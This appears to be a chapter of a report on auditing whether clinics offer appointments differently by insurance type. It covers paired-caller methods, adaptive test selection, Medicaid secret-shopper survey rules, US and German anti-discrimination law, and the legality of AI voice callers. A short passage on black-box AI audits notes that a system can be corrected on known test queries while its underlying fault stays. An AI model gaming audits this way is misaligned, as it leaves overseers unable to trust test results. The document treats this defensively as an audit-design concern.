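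A study of Uber shows how much of a hidden rule an outsider can recover. In *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015) used a script to imitate 43 copies of Uber's app in San Francisco and Manhattan for four weeks. They worked out that Uber divided each city into areas with separate surge prices and updated them every five minutes. They also found that customers in the same area could see different prices at the same moment, which Uber's engineers traced to a bug. An unexplained gap in appointments between insurance groups could likewise be an unintended fault.

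Chen and colleagues could not work out Uber's surge-price formula. Models that used the supply of cars, demand, waiting times and the current price explained only 37% to 57% of the variation in the next price. The researchers suspected that Uber used data they couldn't see, although surge prices may also just be noisy. They thought Uber probably hadn't recognised their accounts, but a booking system that can recognise testers could treat them differently from real patients.

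For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and Datta worked with Uber drivers and union organisers in the UK to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. They found that pay fell and Uber's share rose after the company introduced dynamic pricing. Real patients could pool their booking histories in the same way, and unlike invented patients, they have records of attendance. But without random assignment, a before-and-after comparison can pick up the effects of other changes, and volunteers may not be typical.

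The Berlin portal audit allows a similar inference about the source of a rule. All 492 listings used Doctolib, but 172 of them gave both patients the same date. A platform-wide rule against statutory patients would be unlikely to leave a third of the listings unaffected, so the practices' own settings are the more likely source. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer accept that their design can't distinguish higher pay from other motives, such as an expectation of longer consultations. The correlation they found between search rank and early private slots, discussed earlier, doesn't distinguish these motives either.

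### Choosing the next test

Each call uses money and staff time, so it helps to choose tests whose results could change the auditor's conclusion. In *Adaptive Correspondence Experiments*, Avivi, Kline and colleagues (2021) simulated an auditor who looks for employers that discriminate and decides after each reply what to send next. They based the simulation on an experiment with 2,305 real job advertisements.

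The simulated auditor starts with a strong application under a typically white name. If the first three such applications get no reply, which happens at 72% of jobs, the auditor stops applying to that employer. If one gets a reply, the auditor sends the next applications under typically Black names. This approach needed fewer than three applications per job to find as many discriminating employers as a fixed design that sent eight.

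For clinics, the equivalent is to call first as a commercially insured patient and move on if there is no offer. This is a good way to find clinics worth investigating, but it could badly distort the estimated average gap if the analysis ignores how the clinics were selected. Suppose clinics offer any caller a slot half the time, regardless of insurance. If the auditor places Medicaid calls only to clinics that have just made a commercial offer, the recorded offer rates at those clinics will be 100% for commercial callers and 50% for Medicaid callers, a false gap of 50 points. Avivi and colleagues avoid this error by using a statistical model of how employers behave to interpret each reply. A simpler solution is to use the first call only to select clinics, then place a new pair of calls in random order.

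*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for measuring gaps between groups in the outputs of AI language models that score or classify text. The method trains two stand-in models that match every answer the real system has given so far, one with the largest gap those answers allow and one with the smallest. It then asks the real system the questions on which the stand-ins differ most, and repeats the process until the range between the two gaps is narrow.

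| System under audit | Allowed error in the gap | Queries with this method | Queries with stratified random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing jobs from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing jobs from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The saving is very large when the auditor needs high precision and the bias is known and severe, as in the hate-speech classifier, which the researchers had deliberately biased. The saving in the last row is modest. The method also uses about 50,000 texts with known correct answers, and nobody has such a collection for appointment requests.

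Auditors should still test under conditions where the remaining candidate rules predict different outcomes. In the invented clinic, members of the better-paying Medicaid plan would nearly always get a slot on a quiet day under either a quota or a payment ranking, so testing on quiet days would do little to distinguish the two. Over ten busy days, those members would get about five offers under a payment ranking but at most one under a quota.

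When an auditor relies on cleverly chosen tests, a company could keep its answers to those tests and change the rest of its system afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) therefore proposes a stricter standard, under which the auditor asks enough questions that no such change could move the true gap far from the estimate. Auditors of clinics can't realistically meet that standard, but they can repeat old tests unannounced and mix in new ones.

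### What can be established, bounded or neither

At the invented clinic, the auditor has established that naming Medicaid changes the offer, because nothing else in the profile changed. The effect is 15 points when the calendar is open and 75 when it is nearly full. These results hold for a new patient of that age who asks for those visit types.

Other quantities have limits even if the auditor can't pin them down. Kline and Walters asked how sure anyone can be that a particular employer discriminates. In the original Boston and Chicago experiment, each job got two applications with white names and two with Black names. Suppose an employer calls back only the two white applicants. If race played no part, the two callbacks would fall on that pair one time in six. From the pattern across all employers, Kline and Walters estimated that at most 56% of those who made two callbacks ignored race,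 while 34% of them called only the white pair. The chance that this employer ignores race is therefore at most

(1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 = 27%.

In a later experiment with recent graduates, the limit was 15%. The same calculation, using figures from a clinic audit, would apply to a clinic that offers appointments to both of two callers with commercial insurance and neither of two callers with Medicaid.

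A limit of 15% or 27% is strong grounds for suspicion but not for a public accusation. Kline and Walters calculated that, with ten applications per job, an auditor could identify 7% to 10% of discriminating employers while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2% of those that don't discriminate. At least 90% of discriminating employers would go undetected, so passing such a test doesn't show that a clinic treats payers equally.

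None of these tests can show intent. A clinic may have capped its number of Medicaid patients because of fees or paperwork, or an office manager who has since left may have set the cap years ago.

Auditors can't tell from appointment offers exactly which input the rule uses. The software may use the plan's name or something derived from the plan, such as the copay or a no-show score. Even if matched callers get equal offers, the rule may still use a proxy for insurance status, such as postcode or missed visits, because matching makes the callers the same on those measures.

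Finally, the auditor knows little about cases nobody tried. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 different profiles, even before counting differences in which appointments are open. The rule may treat a child, a Spanish speaker or an urgent complaint differently from the profiles the auditor tested.

### Whether outside access is enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that limits like these make outside testing too weak on its own. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave on untested inputs. An outside auditor also can't separately test the parts of a system, such as a booking system's insurance lookup, calendar and language model. A developer who knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

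Casper and colleagues also want auditors to be able to examine the model's internal workings for what it has learned about a trait, and to see surrounding material such as code, documents, data and the developer's own test results. Companies object that this would expose trade secrets. The researchers answer that auditors could work on the company's premises or through a restricted connection, under confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors.

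Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that models with the same training data or the same design can behave very differently. Only tests of the finished system show what it does, so they regard the ability to query it as the minimum for a meaningful audit. They compare such tests to crash-testing a car. The tests don't require the company to reveal how the system works, and the auditor can reuse them when the company replaces its model.

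An audit of appointment offers measures what patients experience. A patient who gets a date in May instead of March waits two months longer, whichever component caused the delay. Anyone can telephone a clinic or open its portal, so the auditor doesn't need the clinic's cooperation and the clinic can't choose what the auditor sees.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur concede that queries can't reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice, and that auditors often need more access. Outcome tests are the best evidence available of whether Medicaid patients get fewer offers, and looking at the code would be a poor substitute. But an auditor who wants to know why they get fewer needs access to the system's internals or the material surrounding it. Casper and colleagues want both, but the surrounding material is likely to be more useful here,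 because a booking rule is probably found in calendar settings, contracts and written instructions more often than in a model's internal numbers.

### What records add

*Gaps in the Outpatient Referral Cascade for Patients With Medicaid*, mentioned earlier, uses a hospital system's own records of 247,187 referrals. The referrals were made within Mass General Brigham, a large system in Massachusetts, to 39 clinics at one of its hospitals. A referral leaves a record even when no appointment follows, so the study can count patients who never got one.

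Overall, Medicaid patients had 0.80 times the odds of getting an appointment, which fits any of the five rules. The breakdown by plan is more informative. The percentages below assume that 70% of commercial referrals led to an appointment, close to the 69% for all referrals.

| Patients | Odds of an appointment, relative to commercial | Share with an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | 1 | 70% |
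| Hospital system's own Medicaid plan | 0.92 | 68% |
| Other Medicaid plans | 0.61 | 59% |

A blanket refusal of Medicaid can't explain this pattern, because most of the shortfall is among members of other plans. The researchers suggest that these patients run into network restrictions when an emergency department or a ward refers them. But patients choose or change plans for reasons that may also affect their care. Members of the hospital's own plan, for example, may know the system better, which would raise their rate under any rule.

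The odds for Medicaid patients also varied widely across clinics, from 0.25 to 1.91 times those for commercial patients, or a chance of about 37% to 82% on the same assumption. Some of that range must be chance, since some clinics had few Medicaid referrals. The researchers think the rest probably reflects how each clinic sorts and schedules its referrals. A single rule for the whole hospital would not easily produce clinics where Medicaid patients did better than commercial ones.

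Records also show what happens after an appointment is offered. The odds that a Medicaid referral ended in a completed visit were 0.71 times those of a commercial referral. This gap was larger than the one in scheduling, so part of it arose after patients had a date. The study couldn't measure how long patients waited for that date or whether they saw a doctor elsewhere, so it can't show how much of the later loss was due to long waits.

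Records would also let the auditor tell a no-show model from a quota at the invented clinic, because its established patients have attendance histories. Suppose that on busy days, Medicaid patients who had never missed a visit got a slot within 14 days 6% of the time, compared with 5% for Medicaid patients who had missed one and 78% for commercial patients who had missed one. A no-show model should have raised the priority of patients who had never missed a visit and lowered that of commercial patients who had. These figures fit a quota instead, and the auditor could confirm it by finding the cap in the calendar settings.

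## Law, ethics and official use of covert testing

A state Medicaid agency can demand records that outside auditors rarely see, and it can also pay for covert calls to clinics. Many states already make such calls, and a 2024 federal rule will require them. Treating patients differently by insurance is still legal in most cases, and the law is much stricter on AI callers than on human ones.

### The federal survey requirement

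The rule applies to states that deliver Medicaid through managed care plans. eCFR's *Network adequacy standards* limits waits for routine appointments to 10 business days for outpatient mental health and substance use care, and 15 for primary care and for obstetrics and gynaecology. Each state adds one more type of service, chooses the limit for it, and may set shorter limits than the federal ones. When the rule came out, the federal official in charge of Medicaid said managed care had never had an actual standard of access before, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS unveils managed care rule, refutes nursing home rule complaints*.

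Each state must hire an organisation, independent of both its Medicaid agency and the plans, to check compliance by testing two things for each plan every year.

| | Directory accuracy | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| What the caller checks | Network status, address, telephone number, and whether the provider takes new patients | Whether a routine appointment is available within the limit |
| Sample | Random, from all areas the plan covers | The same, with a statistically valid number of providers |
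| Pass mark | None | 90% |
| What follows | The state hears of an error within 3 business days and tells the plan within 3 more | The state posts the results online |

Video and telephone visits count towards the 90% only if the provider also sees the plan's members in person. If a plan falls short, the state must send the federal government a remedy plan with steps to fix the problem within 12 months, and report progress every quarter. Families USA, a consumer advocacy group, objects in its *Federal Budget Reconciliation Law and Other Recent Medicaid Rule-Making Implementation Timeline* that the rule doesn't say how bad a problem must be to require a remedy plan.

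The surveys begin with the first contract year that starts on or after 9 July 2028. Most states start their contract years on 1 January or 1 July, according to Georgetown CCF's *An Explanation of Final Medicaid Managed Care and Access Rules*. States with July contracts miss the date by eight days, so they don't have to start until July 2029. Mercer's *CMS Medicaid Managed Care Final Rule*, a consulting firm's summary, therefore gives the start as January to July 2029, although the few states with September or October contracts would begin in 2028. The limits on waits take effect a year before the surveys, so no federally required survey will check whether plans meet them during that first year.

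The requirement was still in force in late 2026, but it may not survive unchanged. In April, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs both programs, still listed the surveys under 2028 in its *Medicaid and CHIP Policy Implementation Roadmap*. *Medicaid Rules in Administration’s 2026 Unified Agenda* (Kozminski, 2026) then reported that CMS planned to propose changes to Medicaid managed care in July, including to "access requirements". CMS does not appear to have published that proposal, but it published two others in November. One would cut various requirements for hospitals and nursing homes, and the other is aimed at fraud. Neither Legal 500's *Cutting Red Tape And Tightening Eligibility* (2026) nor National Law Review's *Proposed CMS “CRUSH” Rule* (2026) mentions the surveys in its summary. But the first proposal would also end a duty on states to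 report how much of their Medicaid payments to nursing homes goes to staff pay, which shows that CMS is willing to drop reporting rules it adopted only recently.

### What the surveys will miss

The contractor calls only as a Medicaid member, so the results can't show whether a commercially insured caller would have done better. A plan would pass if its members could nearly always get a visit within 14 business days, even if the same offices saw commercial patients within two. Another plan would fail if its offices were so full that only 80% of callers got a visit in time, even if the caller's insurance made no difference.

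The second case is realistic. In the ten-state audit of 2012 and 2013, only 84.7% of primary care offices offered appointments to commercially insured callers, a rate that would have missed the 90% mark however short the waits were. The rate for Medicaid callers was 57.9%, more than 30 points below the mark. Unless access has improved a lot since then, many plans will fail, or states will find a lenient way to count.

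The rule leaves some room for lenient counting because it doesn't specify how to treat a listing that turns out to be wrong. In a recent secret-shopper survey in Maryland, callers could verify insurance coverage for only 46% of listed providers, Families USA reports. If 92% of those verified providers had a timely appointment, a plan would pass when only they were counted, but it would fail badly when all listings were counted, because the rate would fall to 42%. The survey contractor should publish both figures.

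The sample size also affects which plans pass. A plan whose true rate is 87% would reach 90% by chance in about 23% of surveys of 100 providers, but almost never in surveys of 1,000.

Maryland's plans will also have to offer appointments sooner. MedStar Family Choice's *Access and Availability Requirements*, which apply to doctors in that Medicaid plan, allow 30 days for a routine primary care visit, longer than the limit of 15 business days, or three weeks.

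To measure the payer gap, a state could have a second caller contact each sampled office and claim to have a commercial plan. Nothing in the rule prevents this. The rule also requires states to compare what their plans pay with Medicare's rates for some services, according to CMS's *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance Program Managed Care Access, Finance, and Quality*. Together, the two sets of figures could show whether plans that pay more have smaller gaps.

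### Whether a clinic may prefer patients who pay more

No general federal law stops a private practice from preferring patients whose insurers pay more. Doctors may refuse Medicaid altogether, and most states let participating doctors limit how many Medicaid patients they accept. Hospital emergency departments, however, must examine and stabilise anyone who comes, and may not delay the examination to ask about insurance. Federally funded community health centres must also see patients whether or not they can pay.

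The Medicaid statute includes the kind of comparison a paired audit makes. It requires states to pay enough that care is at least as available to Medicaid members as to the general population in the area. A large gap in appointment offers would be good evidence that a state falls short. But the requirement covers the state's payments, not the clinic's conduct, and in *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015) the Supreme Court held that providers couldn't sue to enforce it. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), the Court also stopped patients from suing over another part of the statute, their right to choose among qualified providers. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on the federal government, which can withhold money from a state but rarely does.

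Contracts go further than statutes. Under section 438.206 in the eCFR, a Medicaid plan must ensure that its providers offer hours "no less than the hours of operation offered to commercial enrollees". A clinic that sees commercial patients five days a week and Medicaid patients only on Tuesdays would probably break this rule. A clinic that is open to both all week but gives Medicaid patients only two appointment slots a day might not, because the rule mentions only hours.

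Some contracts close that loophole. One Medicaid clause in Law Insider's *Provider Hours Operation Sample Clauses*, a library of contract language, forbids providers from discriminating against Medicaid members in the order they give appointments and from setting Medicaid-only days. The invented clinic in the previous section, which withheld slots from Medicaid patients on busy days, would breach that clause. The plan could then warn the clinic or end its contract. It may not want to, because it needs the clinic in its network and a clinic that loses its contract sees no Medicaid patients.

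Minnesota instead requires doctors who want to treat patients covered by the state employees' health plan to take Medicaid patients too. They can generally stop accepting new Medicaid patients only when public programs cover at least 20% of their patients. This gives practices a financial reason to accept Medicaid, and it suits clinics that want to limit their losses better than a ban on limiting the number of Medicaid patients would.

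Tenants have stronger legal protection than patients. The voucher case described earlier was based on an Illinois law that has barred landlords since 2023 from rejecting tenants because of their source of income. No general equivalent stops medical practices from rejecting patients because of their insurance, so an AI phone agent that told callers "we don't take Medicaid" would in most cases be stating a lawful policy.

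### When a payer gap becomes race or disability discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, including any practice that takes Medicaid. Insurance status isn't on the list, so treating patients differently because of their insurance can violate this law only through its connection with one of the listed traits.

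The connection can be large. Suppose a children's clinic offers a visit to 80% of commercial callers and 50% of Medicaid callers, and ignores race. If 60% of Black children and 25% of white children have public insurance, the 2014 shares mentioned earlier, and everyone else has commercial insurance, the clinic's offer rates would be

Black children: 0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 80% = 62%

white children: 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 80% = 72.5%

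The payer rule alone would create a racial gap of about 10 points. Lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule harms one group more than another. To prove intentional discrimination, a patient would have to show that the clinic acted because of race, for example by using insurance as an excuse. An audit that varies race and insurance independently is useful evidence of whether it did.

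Disparate impact is much harder to pursue. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under the older civil rights law from which Section 1557 takes its protection against race discrimination. Most courts apply the same limit to Section 1557. That leaves enforcement to government agencies, which have been pulling back. In April 2025, the president ordered them to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules on race. A patient whose only evidence is a difference in treatment by insurance type now has little chance of a remedy for race discrimination.

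Disability discrimination claims follow their own rules. Some people qualify for Medicaid because of a disability, so refusing Medicaid shuts out more disabled people than refusing most other insurance would. But in *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court let Tennessee cut the number of hospital days Medicaid covered, even though disabled members needed more of them, because they still had meaningful access to the benefit. A clinic that turned away only a Medicaid plan designed for disabled adults would have a much weaker defense than one that capped all its Medicaid patients.

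In 2024, the health department added a rule about decision tools to its Section 1557 regulations, and providers have had to comply since May 2025. They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule applies to tools that support clinical decisions, and the department's explanation lists patient scheduling among the uses it leaves out. It therefore probably covers software that ranks referrals by medical urgency, but not a no-show model that uses age or software that decides who shares a slot. The general ban on discrimination still applies to all of them. A federal court struck down the 2024 regulations' provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but that ruling didn't concern the part on tools.

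### German duties and proposals

A German doctor with a statutory licence has firmer obligations than an American doctor with a Medicaid contract. The German doctor must offer statutory patients at least 25 consultation hours a week, and doctors in several specialties must keep five of those hours open to patients without an appointment. The national contract between doctors and sickness funds allows a doctor to refuse a statutory patient only for good reason. Social insurance law also makes it a breach of duty to push patients into paying privately for care that their insurance covers. The self-pay offers that the consumer federation found behind Doctolib's statutory filter may in some cases come close to such a breach, though a notice on a website is weaker evidence of pressure than a conversation with a doctor.

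None of these duties clearly forbids giving a private patient the earlier date. A practice can fill its 25 hours with statutory patients booked two months ahead and see private patients tomorrow in the remaining hours. The general equal treatment law doesn't cover this either, because insurance status isn't among its protected traits. Statutory patients with a referral can call a public appointment service on 116117, which must normally find them a specialist visit within four weeks, but they can't choose the doctor.

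There are two main proposals for reform. The coalition that took office in 2025 agreed that most patients should first see a family doctor, who would set a time within which a specialist had to see them. If no practice had a slot in time, the patient could go to a hospital specialist. The national association of sickness funds wants a more direct change: practices would have to allocate appointments by medical need, regardless of insurance type. Auditors could test compliance with this rule by checking booking portals online. Most of the 283 listings in the Berlin portal audit that gave the private patient an earlier date would presumably have to change their settings. The obvious way to evade the rule would be to remove private slots from the portal and offer them by telephone, so auditors would need to call practices as well.

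### The survey that doctors stopped in 2011

The US government once planned a survey that would have measured the payer gap. In spring 2011, the health department announced that callers posing as patients would telephone 4,185 primary care practices in nine states. Each practice would get one call from someone claiming private insurance and one from someone claiming public insurance. About one in nine would also get a third call from someone who said they were calling for the government, to test whether offices answered differently when they knew who was asking.

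The New York Times put the cost of the planned survey at about $347,000, or roughly $39 for each of some 8,800 calls. After the paper reported the plan in June 2011, doctors called it government snooping, and several politicians also criticized it. The department dropped the survey within days, saying it was not the right time. In 2024, the government ordered far more secret-shopper calls than it had planned in 2011, but without callers posing as privately insured patients.

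The doctors had reasonable objections. Their staff were busy, and an invented patient takes time from real ones. The doctors also resented being deceived by the same government that set or approved the low fees. Many thought the answer was obvious, because everyone knew that primary care was short of doctors and that Medicaid paid badly.

Testers reply that offices answer less accurately when callers say who they are, and the openly identified calls in the 2011 plan would have measured the difference. The objection about fees also favours testing. Doctors who want higher fees have gained more from covert calls than they have lost, because some of the best evidence that higher fees help Medicaid patients get appointments came from simulated-patient calls in the ten-state comparison by Polsky's group.

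### What the deception costs, and who reviews it

An ordinary audit takes little staff time. If each call takes five minutes, 200 pairs use about 33 hours of reception time, or 10 minutes per clinic. The burden grows when many organisations test the same offices. A practice in four Medicaid networks could get eight official calls a year if contractors sampled it every time and called separately to check the directory and the wait for an appointment.

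AI callers could make this worse because they lower the auditor's costs but not the clinic's, which gives the auditor less reason to limit the number of calls. At the $29 an hour implied by the California plan's staffing estimate, a five-minute call costs the clinic about $2.40 in receptionist time, while the software's call costs the auditor about $0.46. Setting a maximum number of calls per clinic in advance, and publishing it, would deal with most of this problem.

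Holding a slot for two minutes and then canceling it harms almost nobody, but a forgotten cancellation takes an appointment away from a patient. The auditor should therefore have a second person check every cancellation the same day.

University researchers usually need a decision from an ethics review board before they call. Many boards conclude that the study isn't human subjects research, because it collects facts about a clinic's booking policy and nothing about the receptionist. That reasoning is convincing if the auditor records only appointment offers and dates, but less so if the auditor also records the receptionist's tone or remarks, as some language and accent studies do.

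If the ethics board treats the receptionist as a research subject, the study doesn't qualify for the US exemption for harmless experiments on behaviour, because that exemption allows deception only if people have agreed beforehand that researchers may mislead them. The board can still waive consent when the risk is minimal and the study would be impossible otherwise. Where appropriate, the researchers must then tell people afterwards.

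Mandell and colleagues sent debriefing letters. Debriefing this way is respectful to staff, but it can expose them, since a manager who knows the date of a call can work out who answered. Letters should therefore go out after the last call to any clinic in the study, and should omit the time and result of the call. Official surveys offer staff less protection, because the federal rule requires the contractor to report directory errors in enough detail for the plan to correct them, which means identifying the provider.

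### Synthetic voices and recordings

A human caller who gives a receptionist a false name breaks few laws, as long as nobody uses a real person's identity or bills an insurer. Withholding the caller's number is legal in the United States. AI callers face more rules.

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Callers need prior consent to use one on a mobile phone, and each call that breaks this rule can cost them $500 to $1,500. The law also bars such calls to a medical office's emergency line. Calls to an ordinary clinic landline need no consent, but therapists who work alone often list a mobile number. If 5% of the 1,160 calls in a small AI audit went to mobile phones, the auditor could owe $29,000 to $87,000.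 That is many times what the software's calls would cost, so it is well worth paying to check every number against a database of mobile lines.

Another part of the same law is a bigger obstacle to covert testing because it requires every artificial-voice message, including one to a business, to begin by stating clearly who is responsible for the call. "I'm calling for a patient" doesn't meet that requirement, and naming the university's health policy group would reveal the test. An auditor could argue that a live two-way conversation isn't a "message", and since a Supreme Court decision of June 2025, judges in private lawsuits no longer have to follow the commission's reading of the law. But that argument is too uncertain a basis for starting a large audit. Until the law is clearer, the safest design in the United States uses human callers and limits AI to analysing their notes.

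Whether the caller must also say that it is an AI depends on the jurisdiction. California's bot law covers online conversations meant to sell something or win a vote, so it doesn't apply to telephone audits. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required AI systems to identify themselves as AI to the people they talk to, unless this is obvious. That rule makes covert AI calls to German practices very hard to defend. It also applies to the practices' own phone agents, so auditors can more easily tell whether software or a person answered.

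US federal law lets one party to a call record it, but California, Florida, Pennsylvania and several other states require everyone's consent. In Germany, recording a private conversation without permission is a crime. A human caller can avoid the issue by taking notes. This is harder for an AI caller, because it has to turn the receptionist's speech into text in order to reply, and some courts may regard a stored transcript as a recording. Many clinics announce that they may record calls, which suggests that their staff expect to be recorded, but it isn't certain that this allows the caller to record too.

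### Website terms and computer-access law

Booking portals usually forbid false accounts and automated collection in their terms of use. American researchers long feared that breaking such terms was a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes access to a computer without authorisation. Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, two of the researchers who had studied Uber's prices, went to court because they wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination using fictitious job seekers and employers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington found that their plan wouldn't violate the act, because breaking a public website's terms doesn't count as unauthorised access. The judge then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced a threat of prosecution under the act.

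That decision doesn't bind other courts, but the Supreme Court moved in the same direction in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Reading open appointment slots on a public page is therefore very unlikely to be a federal crime, though logging in with someone else's password still could be.

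The terms may still be enforceable as a contract. In 2022 the data company hiQ won an appeal that protected its collection of public LinkedIn profiles under the computer-access law, but later that year it lost on LinkedIn's contract claim and accepted a $500,000 judgment. A portal's operator could also close an auditor's accounts on discovering them. An auditor who reads pages by hand without logging in takes the least risk.

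German law is similar. The Federal Court of Justice decided in 2014 that an airline couldn't stop a travel site from collecting its public fares merely because its terms forbade this, as long as the site didn't bypass a technical barrier. German consumer associations can also sue over what they find, as the consumer federation did over Doctolib's filter.
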